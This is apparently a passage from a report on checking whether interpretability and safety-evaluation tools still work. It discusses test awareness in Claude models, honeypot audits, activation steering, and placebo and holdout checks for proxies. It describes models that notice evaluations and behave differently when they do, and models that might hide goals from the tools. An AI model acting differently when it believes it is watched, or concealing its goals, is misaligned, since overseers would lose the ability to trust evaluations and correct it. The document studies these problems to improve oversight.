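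Orgad and colleagues rate Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit of Claude highly on both scales. If they mean the Sonnet 4.5 audit, that rating is questionable under their own definition, because it's unclear which decision would have been different without the steering results. The audit led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests, but the model had already remarked in over 80% of the honeypots that it might be in a test, and those remarks alone were a reason to improve the tests. Steering made the case more urgent by adding evidence that test awareness affected the model's conduct.

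The proposal is most useful for the assumption at the top of the chain, that a developer will act on a finding. It is less useful for judging whether a tool will work on future systems. A developer can clearly act on a language fault traced to its training data, but this is little evidence that the same tool would find a hidden goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that researchers have largely failed to test the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

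### Noticing when a proxy stops tracking its target

The link between a proxy task and its safety use can fail as models change. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the target use, but it gives no rules for who should look, how often, or what result should count as a failure. Without such rules, the people whose tool scored well also decide whether the score is still evidence that the tool suits the target use.

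Developers commonly measure test awareness by counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested, but this proxy can fail unnoticed. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 made such remarks 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. A developer who tracked only the remarks would have concluded that test awareness had fallen by nearly 80%. Asking afterwards is also imperfect, since the question may make the model suspicious, but the opposite trends show that the remarks had stopped being a reliable measure.

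Developers could make checks of this kind routine:

| Check | When to run it | Sign that the link has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same property in another way | With every new model | The two measures move in opposite directions. |
| Compare the test prompts with real use | With every new model or test set | The model recognises the tests far more often than it mistakes real use for a test. |
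| Run the tool and a placebo on newly planted behaviours | With every new family of models | The placebo passes more often, or the tool less often. |
| Run the tool on the saved pre-release version of a model whose fault emerged later | After every such discovery | The tool gives no hint of the fault. |

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder indicated test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. If the readings are accurate, scores on those problems may not show how the model behaves for ordinary users. Because the other tools did so poorly at predicting the § symbol, researchers would also have to check the autoencoder on models whose test awareness is known.

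The placebo check can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the tool's own score. In the invented example above, a pass raised belief to 67% when 10% of useless tools passed. If newer models were easier to prompt into confessing and 40% of useless tools passed, a pass with the same score would raise belief only to 33%.

Someone other than the tool's developers should run these checks, and the threshold for abandoning the proxy should be set beforehand. Even then, the checks are better at showing that success on the proxy doesn't carry over to the safety use than at showing that it does. Rerunning a tool on old models only tests whether it finds faults that people eventually discovered, such as answers in the wrong language. A goal that a model successfully hid wouldn't be among those faults, so a tool could pass every check and still miss such a goal.
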